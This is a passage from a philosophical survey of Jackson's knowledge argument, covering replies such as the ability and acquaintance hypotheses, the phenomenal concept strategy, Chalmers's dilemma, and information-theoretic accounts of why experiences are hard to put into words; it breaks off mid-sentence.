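Michael Tye objected that Mary could know what an experience is like without having Lewis's abilities. Suppose she is looking at a rose of a specific shade, red17. She seems to know what it is like to see red17 while she is looking at it, but she cannot recall or imagine that shade precisely enough to tell it apart from the similar shades red15 and red19.

Coleman replies on Lewis's behalf that Mary may have the abilities while she is looking and lose them immediately afterwards, and that her knowledge would then disappear with them. Her knowledge does seem to disappear, since a week later she no longer knows what red17 in particular looks like.

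Earl Conee's version of the case is harder to answer. In it, Mary cannot visualise anything, but she still seems to know what it is like to see red when she looks at a tomato. Nemirow replied that if Mary cannot visualise, she may also lack this knowledge, since we normally assume that anyone looking at a tomato can imagine its colour. But as Cath notes, this shows only that the knowledge and the ability to imagine the colour normally occur together.

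In *Imagining, Recognizing and Discriminating*, Nanay (2009) argues that each earlier version of the ability hypothesis fails in some cases, and he tries to save the hypothesis by basing it on a different ability.

| Version | Knowing what it is like to see red is the ability to | Problem case |
|---|---|---|
| Nemirow | Imagine seeing red | Someone imagines it incorrectly |
| Lewis | Imagine and recognise seeing red, and perhaps remember it | Some people who went blind late in life can visualise red but cannot recognise it |
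| Mellor | Imagine seeing red in a way that lets one recognise it | The same blind people |
| Nanay | Tell seeing or imagining red apart from seeing or imagining anything else | See below |

Nanay's version accounts for both the blind people and Conee's Mary. The blind people can distinguish imagining red from imagining blue, and Mary can distinguish the colours she sees even though she cannot visualise them. Nanay also says Mary can distinguish red17 from red15 while looking at the rose, because she would see the difference if someone put a sample of red15 beside it.

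This last answer relies on what Mary would do if the sample were there. But Nanay denies that blind people can recognise red just because they would if they saw it. He argues that by that standard we would all have the ability to travel at the speed of light. He therefore needs to distinguish the two cases. Perhaps the difference is that Mary lacks only a piece of coloured paper, whereas the blind people lack working eyes.

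Conee also described someone who seems to have the ability without the knowledge. Martha has seen burgundy and fire engine red but never cherry red, and she is very good at visualising intermediate shades. Someone tells her that cherry red lies between the two. She can now imagine it, but until she does, she seems not to know what it is like to see it. Nanay answers that Martha cannot yet tell cherry red apart from every other shade, and that she is only able to acquire that ability, just as someone who could take a Swahili course is able to learn Swahili but cannot yet speak it.

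### Whether knowing how is knowing facts

Lewis described Mary's gain as knowing how to do something. But Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of factual knowledge. On their view, knowing how to ride a bike means knowing that a particular way of riding is a way for you to ride.

Stoljar presents the resulting problem as a dilemma. Suppose that knowing how to imagine red is knowing some fact. If Mary already knew this fact in her room, she gains no know-how on her release, and the ability hypothesis cannot explain why she seems to learn something. If she did not already know it, she learns a fact on her release.

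Stoljar thinks Lewis can accept that Mary already knew how to imagine red. A pianist who has lost both arms may still know how to play but be unable to, and Mary may likewise have known how to imagine red but been unable to until she saw it. Her new ability can still count as knowledge if "knows what it is like" means knowing an experience rather than an answer.

Schwarz's reading of Lewis suggests a different reply, that even if Mary gains some factual knowledge, this is a problem for Lewis only if the knowledge rules out a possibility that the physical facts left open. Martine Nida-Rümelin's character Marianna seems to gain knowledge of that kind. Marianna leaves a black-and-white room for a room of chairs, tables and walls in arbitrary colours, where she sees the colours but does not know which is red. She can say "so this is red!" only when she goes outside and sees a ripe tomato.

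*Mary and Propositional Knowledge* objects that Marianna is ignorant only because the story withholds physical facts from her, such as how the furniture reflects light. It proposes a Mary who is afraid of colours and leaves her room wearing lenses that keep her vision black and white but display the name of each colour as text. After years outside, she takes off the lenses in front of a wall that she knows is red. She already knew which colour everything was, so the article finds no question that she couldn't have answered before.

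An opponent of physicalism can reply that she still did not know whether the wall would look as it does now or some other way. If both were real possibilities, she has ruled one out. But a physicalist who agrees with Lewis will say the physical facts allowed only one, and she merely could not imagine it. Lewis's claim that the taster rules out nothing therefore depends on physicalism and cannot be used to establish it.

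### Knowledge of a thing

Conee proposed in 1994 that Mary becomes acquainted with an experience rather than gaining a fact or an ability. On this acquaintance hypothesis, knowing what it is like to see red means knowing the experience itself, which requires only having the experience and noticing it. Mary could already have known the facts about how red looks. She could have pointed to someone looking at a tomato and thought "red things look that way", but she lacked direct awareness of that look.

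On this view, knowing what an experience is like does not threaten physicalism, because becoming acquainted with something does not require learning a new fact about it. A book cannot teach someone what an experience is like because it cannot give them the experience.

Knowledge of this kind might end with the experience. In *Knowing what it is like and the three “Rs”* (2024), Cath cites the philosopher Barbara Montero, who remembers that labour pains hurt but not what they felt like. But people often know what something is like long after experiencing it. Conee allows that abilities like those Lewis describes may preserve the knowledge, so the acquaintance and ability accounts may each be partly right.

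Cath objects that Mary would also gain an answer to a question. She might say, "I always wondered what it is like to see red, and now I know," and what she now knows should answer the question she wondered about. Thinking "that is what red is like" about someone else's experience also seems different from thinking it about one's own.

Grzankowski and Tye, in *What Acquaintance Teaches*, accept that Mary must know an answer. They imagine that she has worn contact lenses since birth that let her see only in black and white. When the lenses dissolve, she sees the colours she once painted her room. If someone had mislabelled the paint, she might look at a green wall and think "this is an experience of red". She would then be acquainted with green but would not know what it is like to see red. She would also not know what it is like to see red if she saw it but formed no thought about it.

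They hold that to know what it is like to see red, Mary must know a true answer to that question, and her knowledge must be based on acquaintance with red. Before she saw red, she could in principle have had the same thought, but she could not have based it on acquaintance. This view is compatible with physicalism because there is no non-physical fact for her to learn. A book could not give her the acquaintance this knowledge requires, even if it gave her every true answer.

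Coleman doubts that acquaintance is a kind of knowledge distinct from both knowing facts and knowing how. Grzankowski and Tye reply that knowing things is familiar, though what it takes depends on the thing. Someone who sat in Trafalgar Square for a month would still not know London, but one whiff is enough to know the smell of skunk. They hold that to be conscious of a simple quality like this smell is to know it. They add that acquaintance need not reveal a thing's nature, so someone can know the sensation of hurting without knowing what pain is.

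If being acquainted with red is just being conscious of it, explaining acquaintance means explaining how a physical being can be conscious of red, which is part of the original problem. So the acquaintance hypothesis may answer Jackson's argument, but it does not close the explanatory gap.

### Knowing a fact in a way one can use

Cath thinks that to know what an experience is like is to know a fact about how it feels, in a way that gives us certain abilities. He argues that other kinds of knowledge work like this. Suppose James correctly believes that a bookshop is on Flinders Street in Melbourne, but he does not know the city centre and could not find the shop. If you were lost with him, you might well say that he does not know where it is. We often say that people know something to identify who can act on it.

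A head chef looking for a holiday replacement needs someone who can recognise when a dish has too much salt and imagine how it would taste with more umami. Having true beliefs about these flavours is not enough. On Cath's account, someone who knows what Vegemite tastes like has a true belief about its taste, can imagine and recognise that taste, and can judge that this is what Vegemite tastes like. They must also imagine it accurately. An American whose Australian friends have convinced him that Vegemite is sweet and tastes of liquorice may imagine a taste vividly and still not know what Vegemite tastes like.

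This account keeps the answer condition and explains why the experience condition seems true. Someone who reads an astronaut's description of walking on the moon may learn true answers about how it feels but still be unable to imagine it well. Experience is usually the best way to gain that ability, and often the only practical one. But Cath agrees with Lewis that experience is not strictly necessary, since the knowledge depends on what the belief enables someone to do, not on how they acquired it.

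Cath supports this with a case in which Mary forms a true belief by luck. A usually reliable source tells her that thousands of envelopes all contain red paper. All but one actually contain green paper, but she happens to pick the one with red. She looks at the paper and believes, correctly, that this is what it is like to see red. Philosophers usually deny that a belief true by luck is knowledge. But she could now fetch the red tube from an unlabelled box of paints, and Cath thinks we would be inclined to say that she knows what it is like to see red. Someone who lacks this intuition can still accept his account of James and the chef.

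Cath did not design his account as a reply to Jackson, and it does not settle whether physicalism is true. A physicalist can say that Mary comes to know in a new way something she already knew, and a dualist can accept the same account and say that her belief is about a non-physical feeling. Cath thinks descriptions can give people partial knowledge of what an experience is like. A book could tell Mary how red feels, but it could not easily give her the abilities to imagine and recognise red.

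## Whether our concepts of experience produce the gap

Many a posteriori physicalists think that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way because she acquires a new concept. On their view, the experience of red is a single physical property that people can think about in two ways. Mary's textbooks gave her a physical concept of it. When she sees red, she also acquires a phenomenal concept, a concept of the experience as it feels from the inside. Nobody can reason from the physical concept to the phenomenal one, so there is an epistemic gap even though there is only one property.

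Stoljar called this reply the phenomenal concept strategy. The view it defends is popular among physicalists. In *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism*, Yetter-Chappell cites a 2009 survey in which 138 philosophers of mind thought zombies either inconceivable or conceivable but impossible. Of these, 66% thought them conceivable but impossible.

Physicalists need more than the familiar comparison with heat or water, because people who learn that water is H2O do not go on wondering how that could be so. The strategy therefore looks for something unusual about our concepts of experience. Carruthers and Veillet (2007), in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, say that the crucial feature is isolation. Most concepts have connections with others. For example, someone who judges that a wall is red may withdraw the judgement on learning that the lighting is odd. A phenomenal concept has no a priori connections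 of this kind with physical or functional concepts. If that is true, it would account for three things:

- Mary could not have worked out the phenomenal concept of red from her physical knowledge.
- We can conceive of zombies, because describing a body in physical terms never settles which phenomenal concepts apply to it.
- Physical explanations of experience seem to leave something out, because we can accept every word of them and still ask why the process feels like this.

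### Three accounts of the concepts

Philosophers disagree about what isolates our concepts of experience from physical concepts. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) surveys the main proposals and argues that none can succeed.

Brian Loar proposed in 1990 that phenomenal concepts are recognitional. Someone walking in a desert may learn to recognise a kind of cactus and think "there's another of those" while knowing nothing about its biology, whereas a botanist may have a theoretical concept of the same plant. The walker recognises the cactus by its look, which is a different property from being that kind of cactus. If we recognised a brain state by its feel in the same way, the feel would be a second property that physicalists would also have to account for. Loar therefore held that the feel by which we recognise an experience is itself the property we recognise.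 The concept includes no description of the experience's causes or structure, so nothing in a physical account can show that the concept applies.

Papineau and Balog compare phenomenal concepts to quotation. The phrase "the word 'dog'" refers to a word by containing it, and on their view a thought about one's present pain refers to the pain in the same way. *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Balog 2012) contrasts this with a thought about water, which refers to water no matter which neurons make it up, as long as it has the right causal connections to water. Thoughts about past pains, or other people's, depend on thoughts about one's own present pain.

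This structure would produce the gap in two ways. First, the concept picks out pain without describing it, so we cannot match it to a physical description or rule out zombies by reasoning. Second, a thought that uses the concept contains a pain, so having the thought hurts, whereas thinking about C-fibres does not. A physical description therefore seems to leave out the pain even if it describes the same state.

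John Perry, Jenann Ismael and others compare phenomenal concepts to words such as "here" and "now". Someone with a complete physical description of brains could not work out which state is "this state", just as someone with a complete history of the universe could not work out what time it is now. Yetter-Chappell explains that Perry imagines the mind as a filing system. Permanent files store what Mary has learned from books, and a temporary file holds whatever she is perceiving. When she first sees red, the experience goes into the temporary file, but nothing connects it to her permanent file on red. She can connect them if she realises that she is looking at a tomato, because she has read that tomatoes look red.

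Chalmers's objection to the case of John in Amsterdam also applies to the comparison with "now", because other people with complete physical knowledge might still not know what seeing red is like for Mary. Chalmers adds that Mary can discover that this state is *such-and-such*, where "this state" merely points to her experience and "such-and-such" expresses how it feels. Unlike "this state is this state", that discovery is informative, so her concept of how red feels must involve more than pointing.

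### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers's main argument applies to all three accounts. Let C be the feature that is supposed to make phenomenal concepts special, such as containing the experience they refer to. The strategy needs C to explain our epistemic situation, and it needs physical facts to explain C. Someone's epistemic situation, as Chalmers uses the term, consists of which of their beliefs are true, how well justified they are and whether they are informative. He argues as follows:

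1. Either we can conceive of a physical duplicate of a person that lacks C, or we cannot.
2. If we can, the physical facts do not explain C, because they leave open whether someone has it.
3. If we cannot, then the zombies we conceive of have C too.
4. But those zombies are not in our epistemic situation.
5. So if they have C, C does not explain our epistemic situation.
6. Therefore either the physical facts do not explain C, or C does not explain our epistemic situation.

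The argument needs only the claim that zombies are conceivable, not that they are possible, and a link between conceivability and explanation. A posteriori physicalists usually accept that zombies are conceivable. If having a phenomenal concept simply meant having a concept of something felt, zombies could not have one, and Chalmers would win by definition. To avoid this, he allows physicalists to describe C neutrally, for example as a feature of the concepts people use when they introspect.

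To support step 4, Chalmers imagines a zombie Mary leaving her room. She gains the ability to sort red things from others, and she may learn "I am in this state now", but she doesn't learn what seeing red is like, because for her it isn't like anything. He also imagines two zombies arguing about whether they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond functional role. The zombie who says no seems to be right, although in our world the person who says yes would be.

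Chalmers applies the dilemma to the quotation account by imagining an engineer who designs a device that can place one of its own internal states, N, inside a representation of the form "that state: N". If the engineer replaces N with a different state that does the same job, nothing suggests that the device would detect the change. It can point to its own state but has no knowledge of what that state is like. If we instead assume from the start that N is a felt experience, we can understand how having it gives someone knowledge of how it feels, but we have then assumed experience without explaining it.

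Chalmers calls accounts of the first kind "thin" and those of the second kind "thick". He thinks Papineau's account is thin and Loar's is thick, because Loar does not explain how a brain state could present itself so directly to the person who has it.

One possible response is to require only that C explain why people cannot infer beliefs about experience from physical beliefs. Chalmers grants that a thin account might explain this, and that zombies could have the same disconnected beliefs. But the arguments against physicalism start from what Mary comes to *know*, so an explanation that does not address whether her beliefs are true does not answer those arguments.

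A physicalist could also deny the link between conceivability and explanation, as Block and Stalnaker's view of water would suggest. Chalmers replies that if this removes the gap between physical facts and C, it should also remove the gap between physical facts and experience, making the appeal to phenomenal concepts unnecessary. He does allow that a physicalist could use phenomenal concepts solely to explain Mary's new knowledge, provided she could learn all about the structure of these concepts in her room. That physicalist would still need another answer to the zombie argument and the explanatory gap.

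### Zombies who are right about themselves

Carruthers and Veillet reject step 4. They point out that someone on Twin Earth who says "water is refreshing" is not mistaken, because "water" there refers to XYZ. A zombie's concepts may likewise refer to whatever internal states prompt their use. When the zombie says "I am conscious", it is correctly saying that it has those states. Zombie Mary therefore learns as much as Mary does, but about something else.

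Chalmers considered this reply and objected that it changes the subject. He says that when we conceive of zombies, we imagine beings that have much less to know about themselves, not beings with an equally good substitute for consciousness. Carruthers and Veillet answer that zombies are still badly off, because nothing they know about has any feel. In their view, zombies lack experience rather than knowledge.

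Another objection is that Mary bases her judgements on her awareness of a felt state, which a zombie Mary cannot do. Carruthers and Veillet reply that counting the feeling as part of Mary's epistemic situation would require the strategy to explain experience itself. They say the strategy was meant only to explain why we can conceive of zombies and why we find a gap.

Carruthers and Veillet then describe a zombie twin of Chalmers who has isolated concepts but no experiences. He can think "there could be someone physically just like me who lacked *this*", and no reasoning will reveal a contradiction. So he can conceive of a zombie version of himself, and he will find an explanatory gap between the physical facts and his own states. Experience cannot lead him to these conclusions, because he has none, but his isolated concepts can explain them. Since the real Chalmers has the same kind of concepts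 and reasons in the same way, they conclude that the same explanation is enough for him.

This argument does not depend on whether the zombie's beliefs are true. A child may behave well because he believes Santa will bring him presents, even though there is no Santa. Similarly, isolated concepts could explain the zombie's reasoning even if they referred to nothing.

If zombies share our epistemic situation, the dilemma fails. But the view that they share it depends on the claim that a concept refers to whatever prompts it and that knowledge like Mary's requires nothing more. Someone who thinks Mary's discovery is richer than "I am in this state" has no reason to accept that zombie Mary makes an equivalent one, so for that person step 4 survives.

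The argument about Chalmers's twin is more successful, because it explains why a purely physical reasoner would report a gap. Chalmers thinks this kind of explanation suits a priori physicalists better, since they say the gap is only apparent. A posteriori physicalists say the gap is real and Mary gains real knowledge, so they need to explain more than why people believe there is a gap.

Carruthers and Veillet draw two conclusions. The weaker is that zombies and the explanatory gap are no longer evidence against physicalism, which may still be false. The stronger is that there is nothing more to phenomenal concepts than the features their physicalist account describes, so experience itself must have a physical explanation. The stronger conclusion does not follow from the argument about the twin, because experience may still need an explanation of its own even if it plays no part in explaining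 why people find zombies conceivable.

### Balog's stalemate

Balog accepts step 4 and much of Chalmers's conclusion. She replies that we can describe the special feature C in physical terms or in terms of how experience feels, and that each half of the dilemma is true of C under only one of these descriptions.

| How we describe C | Do the physical facts explain C, so described? | Does C, so described, explain what Mary learns? |
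|---|---|---|
| In physical terms | Yes | No |
| In terms of how experience feels | No | Yes |

Balog argues that both rows could describe the same fact, because whether a fact explains something can depend on how we describe that fact. For example, "the dog's owner is at the door" makes clear why the dog is excited, but "a man in a grey coat is at the door" does not, even if he is the owner. The dilemma therefore shows that there is a second explanatory gap, between the physical facts and our phenomenal concepts, but not that those concepts are non-physical.

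Chalmers had anticipated this too. If physicalists already have a good reason to think an explanatory gap is compatible with physicalism, they do not need phenomenal concepts. If they have no such reason, a second gap only adds to their problem.

Balog answers that phenomenal concepts are the reason. Opponents of physicalism claim to know a priori that gaps like these reflect a gap in the world. A physicalist can refute that claim just by describing, without contradiction, a purely physical world in which quotation-like concepts produce both gaps. Chalmers can call her description incoherent only by relying on the principle she is challenging. She admits that she has to assume the principle is false. Each side can defeat the other if allowed its own starting point. Balog thinks only an overall comparison of the two theories, including their simplicity and their treatment of mental causes,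 could decide between them.

This is a good defence of the consistency of a posteriori physicalism, but Chalmers was arguing that phenomenal concepts give the view no support, not that it is false. Balog's position is less secure against that argument. She says the strategy physically explains why we cannot explain experience physically. But by her own account, C explains what Mary learns only when we describe it in terms of how experience feels, and the physical facts do not explain C under that description. They can explain only why no chain of reasoning connects physical and phenomenal concepts. Balog also concedes that the second gap makes it reasonable, and even plausible, to think that phenomenal concepts put us in touch with something non-physical.

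### Whether Mary could borrow the concept

The phenomenal concept strategy assumes that Mary lacks a concept until she sees red. In *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts* (2009), Ball denies that any concept requires a particular kind of experience. Michael Tye, who had earlier defended the strategy, reached a similar view the same year.

Their argument builds on a case devised by Tyler Burge. A patient tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so he is wrong, but to be wrong about arthritis he must have the concept of arthritis. He has it because he uses the word as a member of a community whose experts know what it means. Mary also belongs to such a community. She can read about what seeing red is like, discuss it with people who have seen red and wonder about it herself. In *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, a reply to a critic, Ball says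 that she can have the same concepts of colour experience as people with normal sight.

If Mary already has the concept before she leaves the room, acquiring it cannot explain what changes when she leaves. Physicalists would then lose their favourite reply to Jackson, but *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts* concludes that Jackson's argument would also fail, because it too depends on Mary lacking certain concepts.

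Torin Alter had suggested that Mary has the concept but has not mastered it. That description seems to fit Burge's patient, who has the concept of arthritis but understands it poorly. Ball argues that no appeal to mastery will save either Jackson's argument or the physicalist reply.

*The constitutive nature of phenomenal concepts and the limits of externalism* (2026) agrees that the debate about mastery is unproductive and instead rejects the comparison with arthritis. It adopts Chalmers's distinction between several concepts of the same experience. Mary could borrow a relational concept, such as "the experience people typically have when they look at tomatoes", from other speakers. She could also borrow a standing concept, which people keep and use when they are not having the experience. But she could not borrow a pure phenomenal concept, because it has the experience itself as a part.

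The reply is convincing only if there are pure phenomenal concepts, so it depends on something like the quotation account, as the article accepts. The article argues that physicalists must choose between that account and the comparison with "this" and "now", and it rejects the comparison partly because of visual agnosia, a condition in which people can see things but cannot recognise them. A physicalist who gives this reply to Ball must still answer Chalmers's dilemma about the quotation account.

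Macdonald (2004), in *Mary Meets Molyneux*, raises a different doubt about whether Mary gains a separate concept. The title refers to William Molyneux's question to Locke about whether a person born blind, who knew shapes by touch, would recognise them by sight on gaining vision. Macdonald argues that touch and sight may share a single concept of squareness, and cites evidence that young infants match shapes they have felt with shapes they see, without having learned the connection. If so, two people who acquired a concept through different senses may still have the same concept. Colour may be unlike shape, since nobody feels red by touch, but Macdonald thinks that defenders of the strategy need to argue for this.

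### An agent with no gap

Yetter-Chappell accepts that phenomenal concepts exist and may work just as physicalists claim. She argues that they still would not produce the kind of gap that a posteriori physicalists believe in. On their view, even a perfect reasoner with all the right concepts could not deduce Q from P. She thinks that if physicalism is true, we can design an agent who could make this deduction.

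She begins with a computer that has descriptive files, which describe each relevant state the computer can be in, and quotational files, which contain such states. Suppose one state consists of circuits active in a triangular pattern. A quotational file contains that state, and a descriptive file records the same pattern as an array of ones and zeros. The computer could compare the two and detect that they match.

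In Yetter-Chappell's design, the computer matches the state to the description because their structures correspond. If either changed without the other, the computer would no longer match them. A programmer could instead instruct the computer to pair the two files, as one might program it to pair a drawing of a triangle with the word "triangle". But that pairing would be arbitrary, since the programmer could just as easily have paired the drawing with "square".

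Yetter-Chappell then imagines a conscious Mary with this wiring, whose quotational files contain experiences. On first seeing red, this Mary immediately judges that the experience is a certain physical state. If physicalism is true, so is her judgement, and she makes it because the state in her thought is the one her textbooks describe. Yetter-Chappell compares this Mary to a mathematician whose unconscious reasoning mirrors the structure of numbers, and contrasts her with a clairvoyant to whom correct answers just occur.

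Yetter-Chappell argues that the rewired Mary knows this a priori, because she needs the experience only to acquire the concept. The fact that Mary has seen red is not a premise in her reasoning, whereas she would justify "I am thinking about lunch" by the fact that she happens to be thinking about lunch. Her judgement rests instead on the identity between the experience and the physical state, which could not have been otherwise.

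If this is right, a perfect reasoner would not find zombies conceivable, and a posteriori physicalism is false. Yetter-Chappell instead recommends a kind of a priori physicalism that attributes the gap to a limitation of human brains. On this view, ordinary people would still find zombies conceivable however much science they learned, and the ordinary Mary could still mistake a blue banana's colour for yellow. The argument also applies beyond the quotation account, because any being that recognises its own experiences must store information that lets it do so, and Yetter-Chappell thinks a suitably designed brain could match that information with a physical description.

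A defender of a posteriori physicalism might say that the rewired Mary's concepts differ from ours. Yetter-Chappell answers that Mary's concepts have every feature the quotation account requires, so if ours leave a gap, the cause must be our wiring and not the concepts' special structure.

It is less clear that the rewired Mary has a priori knowledge, because she is unaware of the matching and simply finds herself with the judgement. Yetter-Chappell points out that we cannot say how we know that basic rules of logic are valid either. But we can examine a rule of logic and see that denying it makes no sense, whereas we have no description of what the rewired Mary would see in the link between her experience and a brain state. Yetter-Chappell says that doubting the link would seem as bizarre to her as doubting that a thing is itself. Mary's confidence might come from insight, but a brain wired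 never to question the link would produce the same confidence.

The argument also assumes physicalism, so it cannot persuade a dualist. If experiences were non-physical but always accompanied certain brain states, the same wiring could lead someone to conclude that the two are identical when they are only correlated.

### Knowledge reports and knowledge from within

Each version of the strategy gives concepts of experience a structure that few other concepts have. *Conscious Experiences as Ultimate Seemings* calls most of these theories ad hoc and adds that they may explain why people have intuitions against physicalism but not why those intuitions persist. It instead connects concepts of experience with the ordinary concept of justification. On this theory, to think about an experience is to think about a justification that has no justification of its own. For example, someone who believes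 that a tomato is red may justify the belief by saying that it looks red, but has nothing further to justify the claim that it looks red.

In *Is the Knowledge Argument a Frege Puzzle?*, Sassarini (2025) goes further and argues that the intuition about Mary does not come from anything special about consciousness. Gottlob Frege described a puzzle about names. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both Venus. Jane may know that Hesperus is the brightest planet in the evening but say she doesn't know that Phosphorus is, although both sentences say the same thing about the same planet.

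To compare the cases, Sassarini divides Mary's progress into stages. In her room, Mary knows that a certain physical property is what experiences of red are like. Later she sees something red without being told its colour, and she names what the experience is like "wow". Finally someone tells her that wow is that physical property. Philosophers of language disagree about what Jane learns when she hears that Hesperus is Phosphorus, and physicalists can give any of the same answers about Mary:

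- She learns a new proposition, because propositions depend on how we think of things as well as on what they are about.
- She already knew the proposition, but we do not count her as knowing it in the relevant sense until she thinks of it in the new way.
- She learns nothing, and it only seems that she does.

Sassarini argues that the earlier stage, when Mary first sees red, raises the same puzzle. To know what seeing red is like is to know a truth about how it feels, and if physicalism is true, that truth concerns a property Mary had already read about.

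One might object that Jane rules out a real possibility, that the brightest planets of the morning and evening are different, whereas Mary rules out none. Sassarini replies that Mary also learns something that could have been false, for instance that the colour called "red" produces the kind of experience she had on leaving her room. This seems too trivial to be what amazes her, but ordinary discoveries of identity can be trivial too, as when someone sees two ends of an object sticking out from behind a tree and realises that "that is that".

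Some philosophers object that Mary's knowledge is too rich for this comparison. Sassarini replies that if "rich" means that Mary has learned new non-physical facts, these philosophers are assuming that physicalism is false. If it means that her new thoughts differ from her old ones, new ways of thinking explain the difference. Sassarini suggests that the richness comes from acquaintance, since Mary now thinks about the property through her experience of it.

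This may be enough to answer Jackson, whose argument depends on Mary learning a new fact, but it does less to close the explanatory gap. Once Jane accepts that Hesperus is Phosphorus, she has no reason to ask how they could be the same planet, but Mary could accept that wow is a physical property and still find it baffling. Sassarini also leaves open what acquaintance is, and Chalmers's dilemma applies to acquaintance as much as to concepts. If zombies have acquaintance, it does not explain what Mary gains, and if they lack it, the physical facts do not explain acquaintance.

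In *A response to Mary* (2025), the philosopher Jenann Ismael and the physicist Carlo Rovelli argue that physicalists should have expected Mary to learn something. They start from the claim that if everything is physical, so is knowledge. Mary's brain is in one state when she knows what happens in other people's brains as they look at tomatoes, and in another after she sees red. Physicalism doesn't imply that being in the first state puts her in the second.

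They compare her to a computer that can detect whether other computers are broken without being broken itself. They also imagine a room of small robots, each with a light bulb that comes on when the robot reaches a special spot and then stays on. Every robot keeps a complete record of where all the robots are and which bulbs are lit. Suppose we say that a robot "knows what it is like" to be at the spot only if its own bulb is lit. A robot called Mary can then have a complete record of the relevant physical facts and still not know what being at the spot is like. When it reaches the spot, its bulb comes on, and gaining this knowledge involves nothing more than that.

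Ismael and Rovelli say they are defending physicalism against Jackson's argument, not arguing that physicalism is true. Their examples show that complete information about a state is different from being in it. But a computer does not know anything just by being broken, and the robot counts as knowing only because of how they define the phrase. To explain why Mary's new state is a state of knowledge, they appeal to thoughts that use "I" and "this state", which raises the same difficulties as the comparison with "now". A zombie could be in the same physical state as Mary and think "I am in this state" too. The robots also reach the spot and light their bulbs, but no one has reason to think they feel anything, so the example does not explain why there is something it is like for Mary to be in her new state.

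## Why experiences are hard to put into words

Locke held that no words could give anyone the taste of pineapple. Philosophers call such an experience ineffable, meaning that people cannot communicate it in words. This can happen for two reasons. An experience may contain more detail than a speaker has words for, such as the exact pink of a sunset, in which case a larger vocabulary would help. It may also be of a kind that no description could convey to someone who has never had anything like it, however large the speaker's vocabulary.

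### Shades and words

English has only eleven basic colour names, such as "red", "brown" and "grey", but people can tell apart far more colours. *A psychophysical analysis of the discernible palette for colour names* (Lee, Vazirian and colleagues, 2024) lists an early estimate of about 10 million, a later one of 2.28 million, and one team's minimum of 1.7 million. BioNumbers, a database of biological quantities, gives one to two million.

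Information theory measures the difference in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Three bits are enough to single out one of eight shades, because each answer halves the number of shades left. In general, singling out one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits.

| What someone has to single out | Number of options | Bits |
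|---|---|---|
| A basic colour name | 11 | 3.5 |
| A shade, if people distinguish a million | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
| A shade, if people distinguish 2.28 million | 2,280,000 | 21.1 |
| A shade, if people distinguish 10 million | 10,000,000 | 23.3 |
| A colour code on a standard screen | 16,777,216 | 24 |

If the eleven names divided a million shades evenly, a name would supply about 3.5 of the 20 bits, and someone who heard "pink" would still have about 90,000 shades to choose from. Lee and colleagues reached a similar figure by experiment. They asked 31 people to pick three colours on a calibrated screen for each of nine names, making the second and third choices as different as the name allowed. From the range of choices, they estimated that English speakers would call nearly 100,000 distinguishable colours "pink", more than 160,000 "green" and fewer than 4,000 "grey", so the names do not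 divide the shades evenly.

A phrase such as "pale bluish pink" supplies some of the missing bits, and a code can supply them all. Standard screens specify each colour by three numbers from 0 to 255, which gives more than enough codes to label every distinguishable shade. Two people with the same colour chart could use these codes to tell each other exactly which shade they mean.

Suppose someone without colour vision memorises the chart. With a suitable instrument, she can give the correct code for any surface. The codes remove the limit of detail, but she has learned nothing from them about how any shade looks.

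Words can fail to convey even an experience with almost no detail. If a creature could experience only one smell, which was either present or absent, we could record its state in a single bit, but we would still not know what the smell was like.

In *Can We Really See a Million Colours?*, Papineau (2015) doubts that colour experience is as detailed as these figures suggest. The evidence that people can distinguish a million colours comes from showing them two samples side by side. When people see the samples one after the other, most can reliably tell apart only a few dozen. The usual explanation is that they forget the exact shade, but Papineau suggests that they may never have had such a specific experience. On his view, the visual system assigns a single surface to one of perhaps a hundred categories, and a separate process registers how two neighbouring surfaces differ. Two slightly different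 shades of orange could then look the same when seen separately.

A hundred categories would need only 6.6 bits, so the eleven names would leave out about three bits. Papineau chose a hundred for illustration, and he thinks painters may have many more categories than other people. Counts also depend on the test. *The well-tempered color circle* reports that people could reliably distinguish a median of 58 hues around a colour circle, not counting differences in lightness or saturation.

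Papineau imagines a friend looking at two samples that you cannot see. The friend says that both are orange, and that the left one is redder, less yellow, less saturated and brighter. Papineau thinks you would learn nothing more about their colours by looking for yourself. Even if he is right, you fully understand this report only because you have seen orange before. It would still not convey what the colours look like to someone without colour vision.

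### Information lost before we speak

*Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States* (Ji, Elmoznino et al., 2023) explains ineffability as the loss of information between an experience and a report of it. It measures the richness of an experience X by its entropy, H(X), the average number of bits needed to specify which of the possible experiences someone is having. If Y is the person's report, the loss is H(X|Y), the uncertainty about X that remains once we know Y. This equals H(X) − I(X;Y), where I(X;Y) is the information X and Y share. In the colour example, H(X) is about 20 bits and I(X;Y) is about 3.5, so the loss is about 16.5 bits.

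In Ji and colleagues' model, some of the information loss occurs in working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while we use it. Neural activity there tends to settle into stable patterns called attractors, much as a ball dropped anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. The ball's final position doesn't show where it started. Many different sequences of brain activity likewise end in the same attractor, so the attractor carries less information than the sequence that led to it. Ji and colleagues draw on the theory that only stable patterns become available to the brain systems that control speech and long-term memory.

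Putting the experience into words loses more information. A text of n characters from an alphabet of 256 carries at most 8n bits, whereas the state of a brain depends on up to about 100 billion neurons. Someone who says she saw a fat cat leaves out its colour, its pose and everything around it. Her report cannot include details that working memory has already lost.

The model may also explain why people think they experience more than they can say. In a 1960 experiment by George Sperling, people briefly saw a grid of characters. They could usually name the four or so characters in whichever row he then asked about. They couldn't name those in the other rows, but they could still report that they had seen more. Ji and colleagues suggest that working memory held the characters in the row he asked about, a summary of the whole grid, and an estimate of how much the summary left out. A purely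 physical system could therefore correctly report that it had taken in more than it could describe.

Ji and colleagues leave open whether people ever consciously experienced the characters they could not name. Even if people experience only what reaches a stable state in working memory, they will usually leave out some of it when they put it into words.

### Alice, Bob and Mary

Ji and colleagues also consider a case involving the limit of kind, in which Alice tries to describe seeing red to Bob, who has been blind from birth. Entropy is a poor measure here because it depends only on how reliably two things go together. If Bob thought of Beethoven whenever Alice thought of tennis, his thoughts would be a reliable guide to hers without being anything like them. Ji and colleagues therefore use Kolmogorov complexity, which here means the length of the shortest computer program that could reconstruct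 Alice's experience from what Bob has to work with.

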